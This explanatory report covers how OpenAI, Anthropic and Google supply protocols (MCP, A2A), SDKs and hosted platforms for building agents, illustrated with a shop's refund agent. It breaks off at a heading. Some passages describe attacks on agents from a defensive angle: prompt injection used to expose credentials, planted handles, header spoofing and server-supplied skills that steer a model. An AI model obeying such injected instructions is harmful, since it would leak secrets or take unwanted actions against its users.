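# How frontier AI developers' protocols, software kits and platforms let others build autonomous agents

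## What is an agent made of, and which parts do frontier developers supply?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose and use tools over several steps to pursue a goal with limited human input. Unlike a chatbot that can only explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can issue the refund. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. All three offer their own agents, and since late 2024 they have also released parts that other people use to build agents. These parts include protocols, which are shared rules for how programs exchange messages; software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries of ready-made code; and hosted platforms, which run finished agents on the developer's servers. Outside builders, the people and organisations who make agents on someone else's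 models or infrastructure, can now write most of the software around the model themselves or use a frontier developer's.

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users", wording that the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI API*, called "somewhat mushy". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 prominent agent products, used stricter criteria. A product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, work from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as converse, and adapt to new tasks. An agent that only handles refunds would fit OpenAI's definition but fail the last of these criteria. Any count of agents therefore depends on the definition used.

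### One agent, part by part

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle complaints. When a customer writes that her new shoes arrived with a split sole, the agent should read the message, look up the order and refund her. OpenAI launched its Agents SDK with a code sample that contains a support agent much like this one. The agent has a function named `submit_refund_request`, which takes an item number and a reason. Programmers have to write the code that issues the refund themselves, and the sample only marks where it belongs with a comment.

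The model takes in text and produces text. It receives the customer's complaint, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it needs. It then outputs either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model doesn't run the function itself, so a tool call for `look_up_order` with the customer's order number has no effect until another program acts on it.

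That other program is the loop, which is ordinary code. It sends the text to the model, receives the tool call, runs the function, appends the result and sends everything back. For the split sole, this might take three passes. The model calls the lookup function on the first pass and gets back the price and delivery date, then calls the refund function on the second. On the third, it writes the customer a message with no tool call, and the loop stops.

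The order lookup tool only reads data, while the refund tool changes something outside the model, which makes it an action tool. This difference matters for safety because a wrong refund costs money, whereas a wrong lookup only wastes a moment. Repeating the same refund error over a thousand complaints costs a thousand times as much.

Memory is a problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The record of a dispute that runs for weeks may not fit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the usual remedies: replace the older text with a summary, write notes to a file, or delete old tool results. Each requires guessing what later steps will need, and a wrong guess can lose an important detail. Anthropic therefore kept a log of every event outside the context window, so that software can fetch earlier parts. Such a log would also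 let the shop check afterwards why a customer got her money.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent's code can reach. The refund agent as described does not need one, because the model only fills in arguments for functions that the shop wrote. It would need one if the shop let the model write and run its own code, for example to calculate a partial refund across a spreadsheet of bundled items. That code might be faulty, or it might result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a message or web page and the model follows it as an instruction. Anthropic's first design kept passwords and access tokens in the same container as the model's code, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. The engineers moved the credentials to a vault that the sandbox cannot reach.

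Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and when a person must approve an action. The shop might let the agent issue refunds under $50 but require an employee to approve larger ones. Programmers also add guardrails, which are checks on an agent's inputs, outputs or actions that can stop or alter a run.

Orchestration means deciding which model, agent or tool acts next and passing results between them. In OpenAI's sample, a triage agent receives every message and hands it to either the support agent or a shopping assistant. Orchestration can also involve more than one company, for instance if the shop's agent passes the damage claim to the delivery firm's agent.

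Programmers call the software around the model the harness. It runs the loop, carries out tool calls, manages memory and enforces permissions. Harness code goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added resets to the harness to compensate. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful. Builders who write their own harness have to keep it up to date themselves. Anthropic sells a service that does this for them, which is a reason to discount its account a little, but the example is specific and the problem is plausible for anyone who changes models often.

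### Which infrastructure supplies which part

The oldest product is the model API (application programming interface), through which a builder's program sends text to a model on the developer's servers. The builder pays by the amount of text. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the arrangement as one request and one model turn, after which the builder's application determines what happens. The builder had to supply everything else in the refund agent. OpenAI has since taken over part of the loop. Its Responses API, released in March 2025, comes with web search, file search and a tool for operating a computer, and a single request can cover several tool uses and model turns.

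Protocols connect agents to tools, data and other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, governs how AI applications find and use external tools and data. The shop can put its order database behind an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data through the protocol, and connect it to any application that supports MCP. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard from Google, governs how separately built agents find each other and delegate tasks, so the shop's agent can use it to connect to the delivery firm's agent. Neither protocol contains a model or a loop, so neither makes an agent by itself.

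SDKs supply the harness. OpenAI's Agents SDK provides the loop, handoffs between agents, guardrails and a record of each run. In 2026, OpenAI added configurable memory and support for sandboxes, which builders can supply themselves or get from one of seven outside providers (*The next evolution of the Agents SDK*). The Claude Agent SDK gives outside developers the same software that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent.

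A harness still needs somewhere to run. Anthropic lists six problems that remain when a team moves an agent from a laptop to real customers: hosting, saving progress, handling files, isolating code, guarding credentials, and reconstructing what the agent did. A hosted platform handles most of these. With Claude Managed Agents, the builder defines the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the loop, by default in its own cloud. Other platforms are designed for people who would rather not write code. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) presented Agent Builder, a visual canvas where users drag and connect the steps of a workflow.

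| Infrastructure | Example | What it supplies | What the shop still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Responses API | The model, tool calls, some built-in tools | Writes most of the harness and its own tools |
| Tool protocol | MCP | A common connection to tools and data | Provides model and harness; chooses which tools to allow |
| Agent-to-agent protocol | A2A | A common way to find another agent and delegate to it | Builds its own agent; judges which others to trust |
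| SDK | Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | The harness, with support for memory and sandboxes | Hosts the agent, sets permissions, writes the refund function |
| Hosted platform | Claude Managed Agents | Harness, sandbox, event log, credential vault, servers | Defines the task, the tools and the limits |

Moving down the table trades control for convenience, though how much control a builder gives up is disputed. When OpenAI announced its own SDK in April 2026, it wrote that frameworks which work with any model fail to use frontier models fully, that model providers' SDKs often show too little of the harness, and that managed services constrain where agents run and how they reach sensitive data. By June, Anthropic was offering a version of its managed service that keeps the agent's code and files on infrastructure the customer controls. This addresses part of the complaint about managed services,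 but the loop and the model stay with Anthropic.

### How the parts arrived

Outsiders were building agents before most of these products existed. In October 2022 Harrison Chase, then at a machine-learning startup, released LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting language models to other software. On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a goal into sub-tasks and work through them with tools such as web browsing. It drew enormous attention but worked badly. It got stuck in loops, and every step required another paid request to OpenAI.

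About eleven weeks later, on 13 June 2023, OpenAI published *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The company had trained versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a request needed a function and to output the arguments in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, explained that day that the developer's own code runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The refund agent's loop depends on this mechanism. OpenAI also warned that untrusted text in a tool's output could steer the model into unintended actions, a warning that still applies. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have the user confirm steps with real-world effects, such as a purchase.

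Developers' work widened from the model to the systems around it on 25 November 2024, when Anthropic published *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Anthropic said every new data source needed its own custom connection, and it released MCP to address this, along with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. OpenAI followed on 11 March 2025 with the Agents SDK, the successor to Swarm, an experimental kit it had released in 2024. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) introduced A2A on 9 April 2025 in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describing it as a complement to MCP and naming more than 50 partner companies. AgentKit, which included Agent Builder, came out on 6 October 2025.

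The makers of A2A and MCP no longer have sole control of them. Google announced in June 2025 that it was donating A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic, OpenAI, the payments company Block and others, and MCP moved there. A2A followed on 17 August 2026, by which time over 150 organisations supported the protocol, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). In June 2026, eight months after launching Agent Builder, OpenAI said that it was winding the product down and would withdraw it on 30 November.

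### Four things that "spreading" can mean

People concerned with AI risk care about this infrastructure because an agent can do harm directly, such as by breaking into a website, while a chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on its output. Staufer and colleagues note that researchers often cite highly capable agents as a risk factor for losing control of AI. If the infrastructure makes such agents available to many more people, the precautions a few large companies take with their own products may cover a shrinking share of the agents in use.

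The claim that frontier developers' protocols, software kits and platforms spread the capacity to build agents could mean four things: that more people build agents, that building one costs less, that the agents people build are more capable or more autonomous, or that builders depend less on the leading developers. These are hard to discuss together because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

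Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This suggests wide interest, but a firm can experiment with an agent it bought, so the figure does not show how many firms built one or what it cost them.

Figures on how much time and effort these tools save come mostly from sellers and their customers. In the AgentKit announcement, the finance-software company Ramp credited Agent Builder with cutting its iteration cycles by 70% and getting an agent live in two sprints (short planning periods in software work) instead of the two quarters it would have expected. Even if those figures are accurate, Ramp had its own engineers and could already build agents, so the tool only helped it do so sooner. Making agents easier to build may well bring in new builders, but confirming that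 would require counting them.

Autonomy needs to be measured separately from the number of agents, because adding ten thousand refund agents with a $50 limit would not make any agent more autonomous. The *AI Agent Index* uses a scale from level 1, at which the user directs the work, to level 5, at which the user only observes. Staufer and colleagues found that people configure agents on business platforms by hand, sometimes with AI help at levels 1 to 2, and that the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. A better model could make agents more capable without any change to the protocols or SDKs.

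Of the 30 products in the index, 20 support MCP, and nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. An open standard for tools can spread widely while the models still come from three companies. Builders' dependence on these companies can even grow as building gets easier. If the shop moves its refund agent from a homemade loop to a hosted platform, its costs may fall, but it will then rely on one company for the model, the harness and the servers. The move doesn't change the number of builders or the refunds the agent issues.

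## How does the Model Context Protocol connect an agent to tools?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies the format of the messages that pass between an AI application and the programs that provide its tools and data. Once the shop moves its order lookup from the refund agent's code to an MCP server, other applications can call the lookup too. The MCP documentation lists Claude, ChatGPT and the code editor Visual Studio Code among the applications that support the protocol.

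### Hosts, clients and servers

The protocol involves three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the shop's refund agent. For each server it uses, the host creates a client, a piece of code that exchanges messages only with that server. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, clients also keep servers apart, so the shop's order server receives no information from its email server unless the host passes it on.

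The specification's first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build and the host should handle the complicated orchestration. A shop that only wants to give agents access to its order database can write a small program and leave the orchestration to the host's developer.

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the model can call, such as the order lookup. Resources are data the host can add to the model's context, such as the shop's returns policy. Prompts are templates for an interaction, such as a standard opening for a damaged-goods complaint.

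The client and server can run on the same machine or on different ones. They exchange text through standard input and output (stdio) when they share a machine, and over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, when they don't. MCP began with the local case. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol's designers had in mind one application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with one process on the user's computer. This suits a programmer who wants an agent to work on her own files, but the shop needs a remote server because hundreds of customers may be complaining at once.

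### One tool call, message by message

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing a function call and its response as JSON. The examples below adapt messages from version 2026-07-28 of the specification to the shop (MCP names its versions by date).

The client first asks what tools exist by sending a request with the method `tools/list`. The server answers with a description of each one:

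```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "look_up_order",
      "description": "Returns the items, prices and delivery date of an order",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"order_number": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["order_number"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
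  }
}
```

The `id` matches the answer to the request. The `inputSchema` lists the arguments the tool takes, here a single order number. The last two fields are hints that let the client reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) and share it between users. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires such hints on completed lists of tools, prompts and resources.

The host puts the name, description and schema into the text it sends to the model. When the customer writes about her split sole, the model outputs a tool call for `look_up_order`, and the client turns it into an MCP request:

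```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "look_up_order",
    "arguments": {"order_number": "58213"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "refund-agent", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {"form": {}}}
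    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` block carries the protocol version, the client's identity and its capabilities. This client can show the user a form if the server needs more information, which MCP calls elicitation. The server runs the lookup and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Order 58213: running shoes, $84, delivered 3 November"
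    }]
  }
}
```

The host appends that text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, as the loop did before MCP was involved. The model doesn't need to produce any MCP messages, so the shop could switch to another company's model without changing the server.

### Counting connectors

The work a shared standard saves depends on how many applications and services have to work together. Suppose a company has 5 AI applications and 40 services, such as its calendar, customer database and code repository. Building a separate connector for each pair would take 5 × 40 = 200 connectors. With MCP, each application needs one client implementation and each service needs one server, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45 components. Adding another service then requires one more server instead of five more connectors.

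The figure of 200 is a maximum, because few companies need every application to reach every service. If each of the 40 services were needed by only one application, the company would need 40 connectors without MCP and 45 implementations with it. The case for MCP is even weaker for the shop, since one agent and one database need one connector. MCP saves small builders work mainly when other people have already written the other side of the connection. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory, so a builder who wants only common services may not have to write any.

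The sum also covers only the writing of connectors. The largest omission is authorization, the arrangements by which a service grants a program access. MCP's maintainers reported in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post that implementers spend most of their integration time on it. A standard can make each grant follow the same steps, but five applications that use 40 services still need up to 200 grants.

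Following the specification also doesn't guarantee a good tool. A server can comply and still offer a tool named `process` with a description so vague that the model calls it at the wrong moment. Even good descriptions take up room in the context window, so Anthropic offers tool search, which loads a definition only when the model needs it. According to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, the company claims this can cut the context used by more than 85% in setups with several servers.

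Each connection may still need its own test, because two programs that both support MCP may support different parts of it. When the API company Zuplo checked the connector in Anthropic's model API on 31 July 2026, it found that the connector handled only tool calls, could not reach local servers and still followed the previous version of the specification (Zuplo's *Messages API MCP connector*). A server that mainly offers resources would work in a client that supports them but be of little use through that connector. The company with 5 applications and 40 services therefore writes 45 implementations but may still have to test close to 200 combinations.

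### The July 2026 revision

The version of 28 July 2026 is MCP's fifth and, according to its maintainers, its largest revision since launch. The changes mostly concern remote servers. MCP's earlier design suited programs communicating on the same computer, which caused problems once companies put servers on the web.

Under the previous version, a client began with a handshake, sending an `initialize` message with its version and capabilities. A server that kept sessions returned a session number, which the client had to include in every later request. Suppose the shop runs four copies of its server to handle the January sales. A load balancer, the program that distributes web traffic, would normally send each request to the next copy in turn. With sessions, it had to send every request in a conversation to the copy that issued the session number, unless all four copies shared a store of sessions.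 If a copy restarted, its sessions could be lost and its clients had to begin again. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* describes the same problem at the scale of millions of simultaneous queries.

In the new version, each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, as in the `tools/call` message above. There is no handshake or protocol-level session, so any copy of the server can answer the request. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's capabilities in advance.

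#### Keeping track without a session

Many tasks still need information to persist between calls. The protocol now uses handles for this, identifiers that the server creates and the model passes back as ordinary arguments. In Jaiswal's example of a checkout, the first call creates the checkout and returns a `basket_id`, the second uses that identifier to add a delivery address, and the third uses it to confirm the order. The shop could do the same with a `return_id` for each complaint.

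The maintainers argue that handles often work better than hidden session state, because a model can carry them from one tool to another. That seems right for a return that passes from the order server to a warehouse server. But a model can copy a handle wrongly, or an attacker can plant someone else's in a message, so the server also has to verify that the caller has a right to the return that the handle identifies.

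Two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, now repeat the method and tool name outside the message body. The shop's gateway, the program through which outside traffic enters, can use them to allow only ten `submit_refund_request` calls a minute without reading the JSON. The server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match. Otherwise an attacker could label a refund as a lookup and get it past the gateway.

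#### Questions in the middle of a task

Sometimes a server needs a person's input to finish a request. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* gives the example of a billing tool that needs confirmation before it issues a refund. Previously, the server sent its question over a connection that both sides had to hold open. Now it ends the exchange by returning a result with the type `input_required` and a list of questions. The client collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached, and any copy of the server can handle it. A server may send questions only while it is handling a request from the client.

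The shop's refund server could return such a question for any refund over $50. Because the shop also wrote the host, it can show the question to an employee instead of the customer.

Sending a call twice is risky when the call pays out money. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. If the shop's server issued the refund before sending its question, or if a client repeated a call after losing the connection, the customer could get $168 for her $84 shoes. The shop's programmers have to prevent that, for instance by making the server reject a second refund on the same `return_id`.

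#### Long jobs and screens

The revision moves some functions into extensions, which are optional additions with their own version numbers. The Tasks extension is for work that takes too long for a single request. A server can answer `tools/call` with a task handle instead of a result, and the client can then check on the task with `tasks/get`, supply information with `tasks/update` or ask to stop it with `tasks/cancel`. The server decides which calls become tasks. If the shop wants its warehouse to inspect the shoes before paying, the agent could start an inspection task, deal with other complaints and fetch the result two days later. The handle is meant to survive a lost connection, but the server has to store the task where all copies of the server can reach it.

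The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply a small web page as well as text. The host displays the page within the conversation in a sandboxed frame, which stops it from reading anything outside itself. Tools declare their pages in advance so that the host can review them. When the user presses a button, the page sends its request through the host, which applies the same approval and logging as it does to any other tool call. Claude began supporting the extension in January. Help Net Security's *Claude expands tool connections using MCP* (2026) describes users editing Asana project boards and previewing Slack messages without leaving the chat.

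#### Logging in, and what the maintainers are retiring

Many early MCP servers ran on the user's machine without a login. Remote servers need one, and MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets one website use a person's account on another without learning the password. The revision brings MCP closer to the way companies already deploy OAuth. Clients must now check which login server issued a response before acting on it. This blocks mix-up attacks, in which a malicious login server tricks a client into handing over a code issued by another login server. The maintainers consider the attack more of a problem for MCP because one client typically connects to many servers.

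A separate extension lets companies that manage access centrally have an administrator approve a server once through their existing sign-in system, and employees are connected when they first log in. Jaiswal reports that some organisations could not adopt MCP without this kind of control. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and enterprise security among the priorities for later versions.

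The maintainers also deprecated three older features, which means that they advise against new use and may eventually remove them:

| Feature | What it did | What builders should use |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Told the server which folders it could work in | Folder paths as tool arguments or server settings |
| Sampling | Let the server request text from the host's model | A direct connection to a model provider |
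| Logging | Sent the server's log messages through MCP | Ordinary logging tools |

Sampling is the most significant of the three features. It let server authors use a model without an account with a model company, because the host supplied the model. Jaiswal explains that it also made it less clear who trusted whom, because a server could use its client's model. Server authors who need a model will now have to arrange and pay for their own. All three features will keep working for at least twelve months, so they will not be removed before 28 July 2027.

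#### Can an ordinary web team run a server?

A team that can run a website can now run a remote MCP server with much the same infrastructure. Requests arrive over HTTP, a plain load balancer distributes them, the gateway identifies each request's purpose from standard headers, and login follows a standard the team has probably used. Anthropic says servers can also run on serverless hosting, where a company rents computing for each request instead of keeping its own machine running.

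Much of the praise for the release came from companies that sell MCP hosting, but some of it is specific enough to be useful. Supabase, which hosts databases, already ran its MCP server without sessions, so it couldn't easily ask users to confirm an action. Its head of product said the new version would let its tools ask users to confirm before running a query that deletes data. Toniato (2026), whose company hosts thousands of MCP servers, writes in *The age of stateless MCP* that the amount of connection state became an obvious problem once remote servers moved from demonstrations into production.

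A shop that runs one copy of its server and handles a few dozen complaints a day benefits less, because it never needed to balance its load. The revision also breaks older servers that relied on session numbers, so their developers have to rewrite that part. They benefit only as clients adopt the new version.

### What MCP leaves to the builder

MCP has no model or loop of its own, and it does no planning. A server can offer a lookup and a refund, but the protocol doesn't determine that the lookup should come first. The Model Context Protocol documentation limits the protocol's scope to the exchange of context and leaves applications to decide how they use language models. The model, the loop and the planning all belong to the host, which the shop has to write, build from an SDK or rent.

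The protocol also cannot enforce a user's consent. The host decides whether a tool call goes ahead at once or waits for approval, and the `tools/call` message above does not show whether a person agreed to it. A server can use elicitation to ask, but a client could answer "yes" to the refund question without showing it to anyone, and the server would receive the same reply. Agentic AI Wiki's *MCP*, an anonymous reference page, says that MCP "standardises the channel, not trust", which is a fair description of the messages themselves. In practice, protection comes from well-made hosts and from servers that restrict what any caller can do.

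### Skills delivered by the server

On 24 November 2026, two years after MCP's launch, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta of Skills over MCP and the general availability of Tasks and Elicitation, with File Uploads to follow. Tasks and Elicitation had been in the July specification, so Claude's users waited about four months for them. Diario TI notes that a narrower beta had reached Claude Code in October.

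MCP servers can now send skills along with their tools. A skill is a set of written instructions for a kind of work, and it supplies some of the procedure that MCP otherwise leaves to the host. Anthropic's *Extending Claude's capabilities with skills and MCP servers* gives the example of preparing for a meeting by looking at the project page first, then the notes of earlier meetings, then the attendees' profiles. Until November, a user or company had to install such instructions separately. Claude loads a skill only when it needs one, and the skill changes whenever the server's owner updates it.

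The first examples come from large software companies. *Claude重磅升级MCP* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Shopify uses skills to help Claude design and update online stores, and HubSpot uses them to guide customers through setup. It also reports that GitHub uses elicitation to make users type a code repository's name before an agent deletes it. File Uploads will let Claude send a PDF or spreadsheet to a server without passing its contents through the context window.

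The refund shop could write a skill that tells any visiting agent to check the delivery date, ask for a photograph and offer an exchange before a refund. Other builders would then not have to work out the shop's procedure. But the shop would be instructing agents that work for its customers, and a customer's agent might do better to ask for the refund straight away.

Diario TI points out that skills give each server's owner influence over how Claude uses its service, and that Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how anyone reviews the instructions. The risk isn't entirely new, because tool descriptions already put a server owner's words in front of the model, but skills are longer and are meant to direct the model's behaviour over many steps. They also update with the server, so a user's agent may later follow different instructions from the ones she read.

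## How does Agent2Agent let separately built agents work together?

Agent2Agent (A2A) specifies how one agent hands work to another that a different team or company built and runs. Suppose the shop is nearly out of running shoes, and its purchasing agent needs a quotation for 400 more pairs. The supplier has its own agent for trade enquiries. Through A2A, the purchasing agent can find the supplier's agent, describe the request, answer questions and collect the quotation as a document. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives a similar example, in which an agent reorders a shop's low-stock item.

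The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the two agents do this without seeing each other's internal state, memory or tools. The supplier has good reason to want this, since its agent may consult cost prices and other customers' discounts.

### Finding the supplier's agent

The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes its agent:

```json
{
  "name": "Quotation agent",
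  "description": "Prepares trade quotations for running shoes",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://supplier.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "key": {"apiKeySecurityScheme": {"location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key"}}
  },
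  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote",
    "name": "Trade quotation",
    "description": "Quotes a price and delivery date for 50 pairs or more",
    "tags": ["quotation", "footwear"]
  }]
}
```

The `skills` field describes what the agent can do, and `supportedInterfaces` gives its address. The `securitySchemes` field specifies how callers authenticate, here with an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller). The shop has to get that key from the supplier beforehand. The supplier can also provide a more detailed card to callers who have authenticated.

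The card has a standard location, `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the supplier's domain, so a shop that knows the supplier's web address can find it. A programmer can also enter the card's details by hand. A shop that doesn't know which suppliers have agents needs a catalogue, but the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* notes that the protocol defines no standard interface for one.

Another gap, according to Ghumare's (2026) two-part guide for builders, *A2A v1.0*, is that A2A describes skills only in words, tags and examples. Matching a job to an agent therefore still takes a model's judgement or the builder's own rules. For example, "quotation" might mean a binding price or a rough estimate, and the two firms have to agree between themselves which it is.

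### One quotation, from request to document

The purchasing agent sends a message asking for a price on 400 pairs, delivered by 1 March. A message consists of parts, each of which holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The supplier's agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For longer work it creates a task, which has an identifier and a state. Here it needs to know the sizes, so it pauses the task:

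```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-311",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-2",
        "contextId": "ctx-19",
        "taskId": "task-311",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{"text": "How many pairs do you need in each size?"}]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The shop's harness passes the question to its model. The model could look up last season's sales through an MCP server, or the harness could put the question to an employee. Either way, the answer goes back in a new message with the same task identifier. The supplier's agent then finishes the job, and the task now contains an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output:

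```json
{
  "id": "task-311",
  "contextId": "ctx-19",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "quote-1",
    "name": "Quotation: 400 pairs at $41, total $16,400",
    "parts": [{
      "url": "https://supplier.example/quotes/311.pdf",
      "mediaType": "application/pdf"
    }]
  }]
}
```

The specification reserves artifacts for results and messages for conversation. It warns that a client may miss some messages if it loses its connection. If a supplier put the price only in a message, the shop might not receive it.

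A task can be in one of eight meaningful states, plus a ninth for "unknown":

| Stage | States | What the purchasing agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Submitted, working | Wait, check progress or ask to cancel |
| Paused | Input required, authorization required | Answer the question, or arrange or refuse the authorization |
| Finished | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | Read the result or start a new task |

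A finished task accepts no more messages. If the shop wants to offer $38 a pair, its agent must start a new task. The agent can reuse the `contextId` so the supplier's agent connects the offer with the first quotation.

The authorization state covers work that needs a credential or a person's approval, such as a credit check on the shop. If the purchasing agent is working for another agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request up. The specification advises sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in a chain could read credentials passed along it. Ghumare adds that the pause itself doesn't authorize anything, and that an agent shouldn't assume a credential given for one pause covers later requests.

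A2A, like MCP, leaves it to builders to guard against repeated requests. An agent may use message identifiers to detect duplicates, but A2A doesn't require it to.

### Waiting for a slow answer

By default, the client's request stays open until the task finishes or pauses. This works for an answer that takes five seconds, but Ghumare suspects it causes many of the timeouts builders see on longer jobs. If a salesperson has to approve the discount the next morning, the purchasing agent should ask for an immediate reply and track the task another way.

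The purchasing agent can follow the task in three ways. It can poll, asking for the task's state at intervals, which works behind almost any firewall but wastes requests. It can hold a connection open and receive a stream of updates, if the supplier's agent supports streaming. Or it can register a web address to which the supplier's server sends a notification when the task changes. Notifications suit the overnight discount best, because the purchasing agent doesn't have to stay connected.

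The supplier's server must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may deliver the same one twice, so the shop's code has to handle duplicates. The shop's code also has to check that each notification is about a task it started. The supplier's server should refuse to send notifications to private network addresses. Otherwise an attacker could register an address inside the supplier's network and use the notifications to reach machines that outsiders can't.

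### Delegating to an agent and calling a tool

The supplier could instead offer a `get_quotation` tool through MCP. Since the July 2026 revision, an MCP tool call can also pause for questions and run for days, so the main remaining difference between the two protocols is who plans the work. When the purchasing agent calls a tool, it fills in arguments that the tool's author defined, and its own model decides what to do next. When it delegates through A2A, it describes the result it wants and the supplier's agent chooses the steps. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* makes the same distinction, between communicating as agents and invoking a single function.

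The division between Agent2Agent and MCP isn't strict. The supplier could put a whole agent behind its MCP tool, and the shop might not know. The two protocols also work together. For example, the supplier's agent may use MCP to check its stock while preparing the quotation.

Delegation can also happen inside one harness, as when OpenAI's sample triage agent hands a customer to the support agent. The shop writes the instructions for both agents and can read everything they do. The blog post *A2A vs MCP* argues that agents in a single codebase may not need A2A because they can call each other directly. A2A becomes useful when separate teams or companies own the agents.

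| | Tool through MCP | Sub-agent in the shop's harness | Supplier's agent through A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the caller sends | Arguments that fit a fixed schema | Instructions and any context the shop chooses | A request in words, files or data |
| Who plans the steps | The caller's model | The sub-agent's model, under the shop's instructions | The supplier's agent |
| What the shop can inspect | The tool's description, inputs and outputs | The model's instructions, tools and full record | The card, messages, task states and artifacts |
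| Who can change how it works | The server's owner | The shop | The supplier |

Hiding how the supplier's agent works protects the supplier's trade secrets but makes mistakes harder to trace. If the quotation is wrong, the shop can't tell whether the supplier's model misread the sizes or used an old price list. Ghumare reports that builders complain about this. One request may pass through two agents and several MCP servers, each with its own records, and the A2A task identifier helps match up only some of those records.

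### What version 1.0 changed

A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0, the first stable version, on 12 March 2026. An Agent Card now gives an ordered list of interfaces instead of a single address. Each interface has a protocol binding, a way of carrying A2A messages over a network. The three standard bindings are JSON-RPC, the convention that MCP also uses; gRPC, a faster binary format common inside large companies; and ordinary web requests that carry JSON. An agent that offers several bindings must provide the same functions through each. The client uses the first interface on the list that it supports.

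Version negotiation works similarly. Each entry gives a version of A2A, and the client sends its version number in a header with every request. If the supplier's agent doesn't support that version, it returns an error. A request without a number counts as version 0.3, so a programmer who forgets the header gets the old protocol.

Multi-tenancy lets several agents share one address. A hosting company could run agents for thirty shoe brands at one address, with a `tenant` value in each request to indicate which brand the caller wants. A2A doesn't define the format of that value. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) states that operators must tie it to the authenticated caller, or a customer of one brand might reach another brand's agent by changing the value.

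Version 1.0 also renamed the task states and changed how messages mark their contents, so code written for 0.3 can't read the new format without a compatibility layer. The project's JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July, more than four months after the freeze.

### What a signed card proves

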